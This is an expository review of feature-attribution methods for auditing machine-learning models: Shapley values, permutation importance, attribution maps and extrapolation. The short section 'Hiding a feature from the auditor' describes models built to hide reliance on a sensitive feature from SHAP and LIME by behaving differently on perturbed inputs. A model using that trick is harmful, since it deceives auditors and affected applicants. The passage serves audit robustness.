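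To compare the versions, Heskes and colleagues take a model that does not use its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$. Both inputs have mean zero, and the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The table gives the score of $x_1$ under four causal relationships that all produce the same data.

| Relationship | Example | Interventional | Observational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
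| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | Season affects temperature, in a model of bike rentals | 0 | $\frac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\frac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | Temperature depends on season, in a model of hotel occupancy | 0 | $\frac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| A third factor causes both | A genetic predisposition to both obesity and sleep apnoea | 0 | $\frac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | Obesity worsens sleep apnoea and vice versa | 0 | $\frac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\frac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

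The observational score can't distinguish the four cases. The causal score is nonzero for $x_1$ only when changing $x_1$ would change $x_2$. A laterality marker has no effect on the patient's lungs, so its causal score in the X-ray example is zero, as is its interventional score.

Interventional and causal Shapley values treat features such as season differently. Heskes and colleagues trained a model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared its predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Interventional scores explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. Causal scores also gave credit to the season, so they explained the cool October day and the mild December day differently.

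Heskes and colleagues consider this closer to how people explain events, since we tend to compare what happened with what would have been normal. They also call for user studies. In a later study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a simpler version that treats every missing feature as independent of all the others, though a clear explanation can still be wrong.

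A causal score can be positive for a feature the model never reads, as in the first row of the table, so a positive score does not show that the model uses the feature. Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct effect, through the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect effect, through other features. The direct effect of $x_1$ is zero in all four rows, so an auditor who reports the two parts separately can avoid concluding that the model uses $x_1$.

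The other drawback is that indirect effects depend on facts about the world. The user has to supply at least a partial causal order, for instance that season affects weather and not the reverse, and the software estimates the strength of the relationship from data. In Sydney, where July is cold, the indirect effect of season would have the opposite sign for the same model. An auditor could mistake this real difference between the two cities for a difference in how the model works.

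### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

All three versions describe a single trained model. If a developer retrains it on the same data with a different random seed, two correlated features may swap places in the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that under certain conditions no choice of score can prevent such swaps.

They call a ranking faithful if it follows the scores of the model in question, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if training can produce one model that scores feature $j$ above feature $k$ and another that scores $k$ above $j$. They call this condition the Rashomon property.

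The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say $j$. A stable ranking then puts $j$ first for both models. But $k$ has the higher score in the second model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The Rashomon property follows if two correlated features are interchangeable in the data, meaning that swapping them would leave every relationship with the outcome the same. Training must also involve some randomness and have no built-in preference for either feature. Under these conditions, each feature ranks above the other in half of all training runs. The theorem doesn't apply if training always produces the same model.

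Correlation alone is not enough to make two features' ranking flip, although the paper's subtitle refers only to "collinearity". In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.7 and their effects on the outcome differed by 0.2 (on a scale where the average effect was 1), and their ranking never flipped. With stronger correlations, the effects must differ more to prevent flips, but the paper's simulations give inconsistent results on how much more. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference of 0.2, rankings flipped 48% of the time in one set of results and never in another.

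Still, the problem seems common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. A Lasso is especially prone to it because it may give all the weight to one feature in a correlated group, and the choice of feature can be random. Chen and colleagues' gene rankings had a related weakness.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that the theorem still applies to observational scores when two features have equal effects and occupy equivalent causal positions. Their experiments on this point are weaker evidence because they used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which, as they note, does not exactly compute the scores in their theorem.

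A flip is less serious under the observational version, however, because the two scores can be close to begin with. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, and two equally accurate models each use only one of them, a different one in each case. The order of the scores reverses from one model to the other under both versions. Under the interventional version, the feature that the model uses gets all the credit, and the other gets zero. Under the observational version, the average size of the used feature's score is only about 1.4 times that of the other feature's score.

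"Faithful" also has a narrow meaning in the theorem. A ranking is faithful if it matches the scores, even if those scores credit a feature the model ignores. An observational ranking of the X-ray features could therefore be faithful in this sense and still mislead the auditor about the marker.

### How much data does it take to separate correlated features?

For a linear model, Caraker and colleagues express the difficulty through the variance of the estimated difference between two features' weights. If the features have correlation $\rho$, the noise in the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $n$ training cases, then

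$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j - \hat\beta_k) \ge \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

When the two features have a correlation of 0.9, a developer needs 10 times as many cases to tell their weights apart as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the developer needs 100 times as many. A modest amount of data from a hospital where the features are less correlated may therefore be more useful than a large amount from one where they are strongly correlated.

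Experiments on the world help only if they break the correlation between the features. If researchers change one feature and the other still follows it with correlation $\rho'$, the number of cases they need grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho')^2$, which is again a factor of 100 when $\rho'$ is 0.9. If the intervention breaks the correlation completely, its original strength no longer matters.

An auditor with access to a trained model can always change one of two correlated features while holding the other fixed, and so measure how the model uses each. The correlation does make it hard to predict which of the two the next model will rely on more.

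For developers who want a ranking that survives retraining, Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their scores. Features that are truly interchangeable then come out tied, so the ranking no longer orders every pair. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of flips from 18.7% to 3.7%. But the order of the perimeter and area of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset still flipped 29.8% of the time after averaging 25 models, and Caraker and colleagues' formula suggests using about 120 models for that pair.

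But the average describes the training procedure, not the model that a hospital has installed. If that model relies on one of two interchangeable features, its users need to know which one, because the two may not be interchangeable at another hospital. An auditor should therefore score the installed model itself and rescore it whenever the developer retrains it.

### Where the debate stood in 2026

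In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional scores as the default for tree-based models of tabular data. They advise also discussing observational scores when the correlation between features is "structural and meaningful", as when one column is a function of another. Gnasso notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for tree-based models, also use interventional scores by default.

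Sarpong and Commey's recommendation is more a convention than a settled finding. They base it on Janzing and colleagues and another paper from 2019, and they finished their literature search in April 2025, a year before the impossibility result. They also note that Kjersti Aas and colleagues disagree, favouring observational scores in risk management because interventional ones test the model on cases that never occur. Their firmest advice is that anyone who publishes a Shapley value should name the value function behind it, since the two versions agree in general only when features are independent.

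## Can an attribution miss a feature the model does use?

An interventional score is zero for a feature the model ignores. It can also be almost zero for a feature the model depends on heavily, if that feature hardly varies in the audit data. An auditor who reads a low score as "not used" could then approve a model that relies on a shortcut.

Suppose a pneumonia model responds to laterality markers, and the auditor's hospital puts the same marker on every X-ray. If the model is linear, the marker's interventional Shapley value, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, is zero on every image, however large its weight $\beta_i$, because its value $x_i$ always equals its average $\mu_i$ in the audit data. The model could still make errors at another hospital, where only some X-rays carry that marker.

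A feature that varies a little has a milder version of the same problem. To rank features across a dataset, auditors usually average the absolute values of the scores. If the feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}|\phi_i| = |\beta_i|\,\mathbb{E}|x_i - \mu_i| = |\beta_i|\,\sigma_i\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,|\beta_i|\,\sigma_i.$$

With a weight of 2, the average is about 1.6 when the standard deviation is 1, and 0.16 when it is 0.1. The gradient is 2 in both cases.

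Averaging also hides rare features. If a marker adds 2 to the output and appears on 1% of the images, its mean absolute score is only 0.04, but its score on each image that has it is 1.98. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives an example from a model of mortality risk, where some medical measurements had low average importance but mattered a great deal for a few people. It recommends plotting every score, because a single average can't distinguish a large, rare effect from a small, common one.

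Reporting the gradient alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because the gradient depends on the feature's units. A model that adds 2 for each year of age adds 1/6 for each month. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's spread in the audit data makes features in different units comparable, but it also makes the score depend on that data.

### Permutation importance

Another common score, permutation importance, comes from work on random forests, which average many decision trees. The auditor shuffles only one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error rises. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before it and call the ratio "model reliance". A ratio of 1 means shuffling does not change the error.

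They also derive a formula for linear models. For the model $f = w_A A + w_B B$ and a true outcome $T$, shuffling B raises the mean squared error by

$$2\,w_B\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,\; T - w_A A).$$

If the model has learned the true relationship, this equals $2 w_B^2 \sigma_B^2$, as *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves for normally distributed data. The spread is now squared, so a feature that varies a tenth as much gets a hundredth of the score.

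Under a distribution shift, the model may no longer match the true relationship, and permutation importance can then miss a feature even if it varies a lot. In the table, the model is always $f = A + 2B$, and only the audit data change. The true outcome is A plus some multiple of B and noise with variance 1.

| Audit data | Standard deviation of B | True change in outcome per unit of B | Error before shuffling B | Error after | Mean absolute Shapley value of B |
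|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1.6 |
| B hardly varies | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| B no longer predicts the outcome | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| B's relationship has reversed | 1 | −1 | 10 | 6 | 1.6 |

The third row should worry an auditor most. B is a shortcut that has stopped working, which has raised the model's error from 1 to 5. But B's permutation importance is zero, because its real values are now no more useful to the model than shuffled ones. In the fourth row, shuffling B improves the model's predictions. Fisher and colleagues note that reliance can fall below 1 in this way when a model treats a feature as positively related to the outcome but the true relationship is negative. A negative importance is therefore worth investigating, though some auditors might dismiss it as noise.

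Measuring how much shuffling changes the model's output, rather than its error, avoids the problem in the last two rows, and Fisher and colleagues mention earlier work that does this. In the example, shuffling B changes the output by a mean square of 8 whenever B's standard deviation is 1, regardless of what has happened to the outcome. This measure also needs no labels, but it still falls to 0.08 when B hardly varies.

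Correlated features can also have low permutation importance because the model divides its weight among them. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) gives a similar warning about a variable with several close substitutes. If two features each have a correlation of 0.6 with an outcome whose variance is 1, Gregorutti and colleagues' formula gives each an importance of 0.72 when the features are uncorrelated, but only 0.22 when they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Shuffling the correlated pair together gives an importance of 0.80, so two low scores don't show that the pair is unimportant to the model.

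### When the gradient is zero too

In a linear model, the gradient shows a feature's weight even if the feature never varies. In a neural network, the gradient can miss a feature the network uses. Many networks are built largely from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a unit's input is negative, the unit is off, and a small change to that input doesn't affect its output.

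For example, suppose a model's output is

$$f = \text{opacity} + 2\max(0,\; m - 0.5),$$

where $m$ is the brightness of a marker, from 0 (absent) to 1. If no audit image has a marker, the unit is off for all of them and the gradient with respect to $m$ is exactly zero. Raising $m$ to 0.4 still does nothing. But adding a full-brightness marker raises the output by 1, which is as much as going from a clear lung to a cloudy one.

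The Shapley value and permutation importance of $m$ are also zero in this example, because $m$ does not vary in the data. The three scores agree only because they all miss a model's use of a feature that does not vary.

### Searching for planted shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, the researchers planted a signal in the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For instance, when the task was to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, the tag "MGH" appeared on images of children before puberty.

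To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the team added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, the model counted as "spurious". If, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% switched, it counted as "normal". This check measures an interventional effect and gives a trustworthy answer to compare the explanations with.

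The team then tested three types of explanation. Feature attributions map the pixels that matter to a prediction. Concept activation, tested here with a method called TCAV, measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user names. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity, treating values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The results below are for the tag, across all three image collections. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

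| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on tagged images, against a map showing only the tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |

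When the images contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it, even for models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the maps' similarity to the map showing only the tag ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal models and from 0.71 to 0.88 for the spurious models. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur.

The "cause for concern" measure covers the case where an auditor's images don't contain the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal the tag in this case, but the numbers are hard to interpret. High similarity would mean that the shortcut model's maps look like a normal model's and give the auditor no warning, yet most of the values are low. The shortcut may not be the cause of these differences, since two normal models trained from different random starts might also produce different maps. A real auditor also wouldn't have a normal model for comparison.

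TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them by name, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect the blur. When the auditor tested only legitimate concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would inspect, its scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. Training-point ranking listed more images with the planted signal for spurious models, but here too the auditor had to know the signal, and also had to start from an image that contained it.

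The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, with warning |
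|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model lower than the normal one, so the explanations had some effect. But they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, and a neutral rating would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model.

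Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise the similarity measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their toy example, the "cause for concern" score was 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for maps of pure noise. Because the score barely separates the two, it is of little use for judging real maps.

As an alternative, they trained 100 models with a planted signal and 100 without it, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On images of simple 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right about models it had not seen, even when the image contained no planted signal and people could see nothing unusual in the explanation. On simple 2D shapes, it was right 59% to 69% of the time for signal-free images of the unaffected classes, compared with 50% for guessing.

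So the maps can contain information about a shortcut that isn't in the picture. But to train the classifier, Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of models they knew had the shortcut, and an auditor who could build those would already know what to look for.

### Watermarks and attribution maps

False alarms like those on the dog photographs matter because researchers have used attribution maps as evidence of shortcuts. In a well-known 2019 example, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark was more common in one class than the other. *Feature salience* describes an experiment that tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the model did not use it.

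The researchers used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and varied which ones carried a translucent watermark across three training conditions. In the confounded condition, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, and in the third condition, on none. They trained 25 convolutional neural networks per condition, using five splits of the data and five random starts.

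The networks in the confounded condition did learn the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks from the balanced condition scored about 0.89 on both.

The researchers then ran five attribution methods on each test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image, so a value of 1 means that the area is no more or less important than the image as a whole. The table shows the results on pictures of cats for Integrated Gradients and for a simple edge-detection filter that uses no model.

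| Source of the map | Image with watermark | Same image without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded training | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced training | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks in training | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.07 |

Across the five methods, whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. An auditor who took a bright watermark as a sign of a shortcut would have been most suspicious of the networks trained without watermarks.

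The researchers conclude that the maps mostly reflect how salient a feature is in the test image, and hardly at all what the model has learned. The experiment doesn't fully support the second claim. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images but 0.87 on balanced ones, so the unfamiliar watermark probably changed their outputs. If so, the networks were using the watermark in the sense defined earlier, and some attribution to it was warranted. The study compares the maps with the training conditions, not with the change in each network's output, so it can't show how much of the attribution was wrong.

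The practical lesson for auditors survives this objection. A map that highlights a watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a network with a harmless response to the watermark produces nearly the same map. (The experiment used one fairly small type of network and default settings, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.)

A further test shows how a map can miss a shortcut. The researchers reversed the colour coding so that black was 1 and white was 0, which leaves the picture unchanged. Retrained networks relied on the watermark as much as before, with an AUC of 0.92 on confounded images and 0.78 on balanced ones. But for the confounded networks, three of the five methods, including Integrated Gradients, now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't.

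The way Integrated Gradients is calculated may explain this. The method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. Adebayo and colleagues used the lowest possible pixel values as the baseline, which is a common choice. A pixel with the lowest value therefore gets no credit, however much the model depends on it, because its difference from the baseline is zero. This difference plays the same role as the distance from the audit average in the linear formula.

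### Reading a low score

A low Shapley value or permutation importance means the feature contributed little to the model's outputs or accuracy in the audit data. That may be enough for a hospital whose future patients and equipment will be like those in the audit. To judge whether the model uses the feature at all, an auditor should first check how much the feature varied in that data. For a roughly linear model, dividing the mean absolute Shapley value by the feature's average distance from its mean recovers the weight, so 0.16 divided by 0.08 gives 2. If the feature never varied, the auditor can't tell from the score whether the model uses it.

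A rare feature may not appear in the audit sample at all. If a marker is on 1% of X-rays, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none, and an auditor needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of at least one. Adding the marker to existing images and rerunning the model is often easier, and Adebayo and colleagues did this when they sorted their models into spurious and normal. If the images are like those the model will receive in deployment, and the output stays the same for every value the feature could take there, the auditor has good grounds to say that the model doesn't use the feature in deployment. This method works only for features that someone has thought to test.

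## Does changing one feature push the model onto inputs it never saw?

Adding a marker to an X-ray gives a picture that some hospital could have produced, but other changes produce cases that could never occur. Shuffling one column of a table can create retired children or people who finished high school before they were born, two examples from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026).

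The main objection to interventional measures is that they break the correlations between features, so they may run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. The model still gives an output for such an input, but that output was never checked against data during training.

### Models that agree on every example

Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the outcome is equal to both of them. Consider the models

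$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $c$ can be any number. The second term is zero whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so every value of $c$ gives the same perfect predictions on the data. But raising $x_2$ by one unit and leaving $x_1$ alone changes the output by $-c$.

| $c$ | Model | Output when both features are 1 | Output when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ | Interventional effect of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
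| −1 | $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | Average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 1 | 11 | −10 |

The data can't determine $c$, so its value depends on how the model is trained. If a developer fits a linear model to these data by gradient descent, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at its starting value. Starting both weights at zero gives $c = -0.5$, while starting them at random gives a random $c$.

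On the existing data, the model is indistinguishable from one that ignores $x_2$, so the effect of −10 doesn't describe its behavior there. But if deployment breaks the correlation, the auditor needs to know this effect, because a patient with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ would get an output of 11 instead of 1.

Whether the correlation can break depends on why it holds. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same temperature recorded by two departments, only a data error will make them differ. If $x_2$ is a marker that one hospital happens to put on the X-rays of sick patients, the correlation will probably break at the next hospital. The data could look identical in both cases, so the auditor has to know something about where the features come from.

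### Shuffling correlated features

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied the problem for permutation importance. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, one had a weight of 0, and the rest had weights from 0.5 to 1.5. Two of the features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of about 0.9, and the other eight features were independent.

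In a random forest, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other features that had the same weight. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 cases and saw the same inflation in random forests, but little of it in linear models and neural networks.

Hooker and Mentch traced the inflation to how decision trees handle unfamiliar inputs. A tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. If two features are nearly equal, splitting on either works about equally well, so the trees in a forest use both. Shuffling then creates cases where one feature is high and the other low. No training cases lie nearby, so the prediction depends on which feature each tree happened to split on. In a smaller simulation where the outcome depended only on $x_1$, this made $x_2$ look important too.

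They count that as an error because $x_2$ had no effect on the outcome. But a forest that splits on $x_2$ does use it, and its predictions would get worse if $x_2$ stopped varying with $x_1$. The importance of $x_2$ is therefore a real finding for someone auditing the forest.

They also trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data and found that the networks disagreed more the farther an input was from the training data. As with $c$, the importance of a correlated feature may depend partly on the random seed.

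Shuffling a feature can greatly exaggerate its importance. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features. The model predicted well on held-out cases, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the model's mean squared error by about 220. House prices have a variance of 84, so the model did much worse on the shuffled data than if it had guessed the average price every time. When they allowed only shuffles that kept the feature's values consistent with the other features, the increase fell to 0.72.

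SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For one house, with an actual price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a predicted price of 6.0, it gave the property tax rate a score of 448. The calculation included altered versions of the house, and the model predicted a price of −1,000 for one of them.

A regression that multiplies features together is an extreme case because its errors grow quickly outside the training data. A random forest can't predict a price of −1,000 because it only averages prices from the training data. Its scores on this dataset barely changed when the team restricted the shuffles. The neural network was in between, and its most inflated score, for access to highways, was about four times as large with free shuffling as with restricted shuffling.

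An auditor can easily check for this by plotting the model's outputs on the altered inputs, as Borgonovo and colleagues did. Outputs far outside the usual range are a sign that extrapolation is driving the score. For images, the auditor can also make an equally unnatural change elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches as well as laterality markers.

### Hiding a feature from the auditor

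A model can also be deliberately built to behave differently on inputs outside the data. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) discusses work by Slack and colleagues on models designed to hide their reliance on a sensitive feature from SHAP and LIME. (LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input.) Roughly, such a model uses the sensitive feature for realistic inputs and switches to a harmless rule for the unrealistic combinations of feature values that these methods create. A lender could therefore apply a discriminatory rule to every real applicant and still pass an audit that relies on SHAP or LIME.

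Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how far two models' attributions can differ when the models agree on realistic inputs. Suppose their outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on realistic inputs and by at most $D$ anywhere. If a share $q$ of the inputs with filled-in features are realistic, the two models' average outputs over those inputs differ by at most

$$\epsilon\,q + D\,(1-q).$$

For example, suppose two models output probabilities, so $D = 1$, and agree to within 0.01 on real applicants. If 80% of the filled-in applicants are realistic, the averages could differ by as much as 0.01 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.208. If all of them are realistic, the averages can differ by at most 0.01, so the lender can hide almost nothing.

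Observational averages use only realistic inputs, so $q$ is 1. According to Lin and colleagues, Frye and colleagues showed that this can expose the hidden feature. This is a reason to use observational scores even if the goal isn't to explain the data. But these scores also credit features the model ignores, so a high score for ethnicity would not prove that the lender's model used it. Where the data allow, the auditor could compare real applicants who differ in ethnicity but match on every other input.

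### What staying on the data costs

Changing a feature while keeping the input realistic requires knowing which values are plausible given the other features. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this because they had simulated their features, but they note that the calculation is rarely possible in practice. Observational Shapley values require such a calculation for every subset of features.

Borgonovo and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by assuming that the features jointly follow a normal distribution once each is transformed to follow a bell curve. They predict each transformed feature from the others, shuffle only the part that the prediction doesn't explain, and reverse the transformation. They prove that this produces realistic cases if the assumption holds.

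A second procedure uses synthetic copies of the features, called "knockoffs", and has a similar proven guarantee under the same assumption, so the two should give similar answers. But in the Boston regression, the importance of land zoning was 0.72 with one and 54 with the other, so at least one of them was probably still producing unrealistic cases or missing realistic ones.

The models $f_c$ illustrate a more basic problem that remains even with a perfect sampler. The table gives three scores for $x_2$ at an input where both features equal 1, with each feature averaging 0 in the data.

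| Model | Interventional Shapley value | Observational Shapley value | Importance when shuffling $x_2$ only among cases with the same $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | −10 | 0.5 | 0 |

In Janzing and colleagues' example, the observational Shapley value gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the model doesn't use. Restricted shuffling correctly gives $x_2$ no credit, but it would also give $x_2$ no credit if the model used only $x_2$. Once $x_1$ is fixed, $x_2$ has only one possible value, so shuffling it changes nothing.

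Weaker correlations have a milder effect. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the correct restricted importance of each feature in the pair falls from 0.167 when the two are independent to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, which is below the 0.044 of a feature with half the weight of either.

Lin and colleagues prove in general that, with observational averages, two models that give the same outputs on all realistic inputs get the same attributions. They think this is perhaps reasonable, and it is if the model will only receive inputs like those in the data. But an auditor worried about a new hospital needs to tell $x_1$ from $x_2$, and no score computed only from the model's outputs on the existing data can do that.

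Gradient methods also extrapolate in this example, although they don't require any large change and Hooker and Mentch say that they do not suffer from extrapolation. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $-c$ at every real case, because even a tiny change to $x_2$ alone breaks the equality $x_1 = x_2$. Following the gradient only along the line $x_1 = x_2$ removes the dependence on $c$, but then both features get 0.5 whatever the model does.

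A small change in the input can also affect observational scores more than interventional ones. Suppose the pneumonia model ignores an image's width, but images 1,023 pixels wide come from a ward where 80% of patients have cloudy lungs, and images 1,024 pixels wide come from a clinic where 20% do. If the model outputs 0.95 for cloudy lungs and 0.05 for clear ones, as before, the average output given only the width is 0.77 for the ward and 0.23 for the clinic. One extra pixel of width therefore changes the observational score a lot but doesn't change the interventional score. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, observational scores are more robust to changes in the model but less robust to changes in the input. They acknowledge that their limits are loose, so the difference may be small in practice.

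Hooker and Mentch also consider removing or shuffling a feature, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy falls. The new model never has to extrapolate. They applied this method to a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high with ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, probably because other columns contain much the same information. Retraining helps someone choose which features to collect, but it is a poor guide to the model already in use, which might rely entirely on the temperature column and fail if the temperature sensor broke.

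### Training on incomplete inputs

A developer can instead include the altered inputs in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested this on text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A common way to measure a word's importance to such a classifier is to replace the word with a special "mask" symbol.

They object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. If a classifier never saw the mask symbol while learning its task, its response to that symbol depends largely on its starting weights and on settings that the developer chose for other reasons. They reject the usual complaint that unfamiliar inputs make the cause of a change ambiguous, since for a given trained model, the output changed because someone replaced the word.

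One study compared five ways of deleting words from a language model's input. It trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, deleted 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and treated a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less familiar to the model. Using the mask symbol or blocking the model's attention to the words reduced accuracy least. Replacing the vectors that represent the words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol did.

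Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. This is surprising, because the approach is the textual version of conditional sampling and should give the most natural sentences. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of naturalness here, because a plausible new word can change a sentence's meaning. A correct prediction for the new sentence may then count as an error because it doesn't match the original label.

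Hase and colleagues then retrained BERT with an extra copy of every example that kept the label but had at least half of its words removed. Accuracy on incomplete sentences rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method almost stopped mattering. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The measured importance of words also changed. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in the ordinary models and 32 points in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, though retraining may also have changed which words the models rely on.

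In the two-feature example, this kind of training would determine the value of $c$. If the developer adds copies with $x_1$ set to zero and copies with $x_2$ set to zero, all with their original labels, the best fit among the models $f_c$ is $c = -0.5$. The effect of $x_2$ then depends on the training data rather than the random seed. But the developer has to do this before the audit, because an outside auditor who retrained a hospital's model would be explaining a different model from the one the hospital uses.

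### Unnatural states inside a network

The same objection applies when researchers change the activations in one layer of a network, because the later layers received only activations from natural inputs during training.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a common kind of intervention, which combines activations from different natural states, must sometimes create unnatural ones. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first activation from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is about $1.41r$ from the centre. This can be ruled out only if every value of each activation can occur with every combination of values of the others.

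The same paper also measured three popular interventions on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping part of the activations between two inputs. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

An unnatural state is sometimes harmless, for instance when the later layers ignore the directions in which it has moved. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which such a state misleads the researcher. The network adds up the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. When the researcher takes the difference between the average class A and class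 B states and adds it to one class B state, the total rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as for some natural class A inputs. The whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, so the experiment doesn't show how the network recognises natural class A inputs, even though it appears to.

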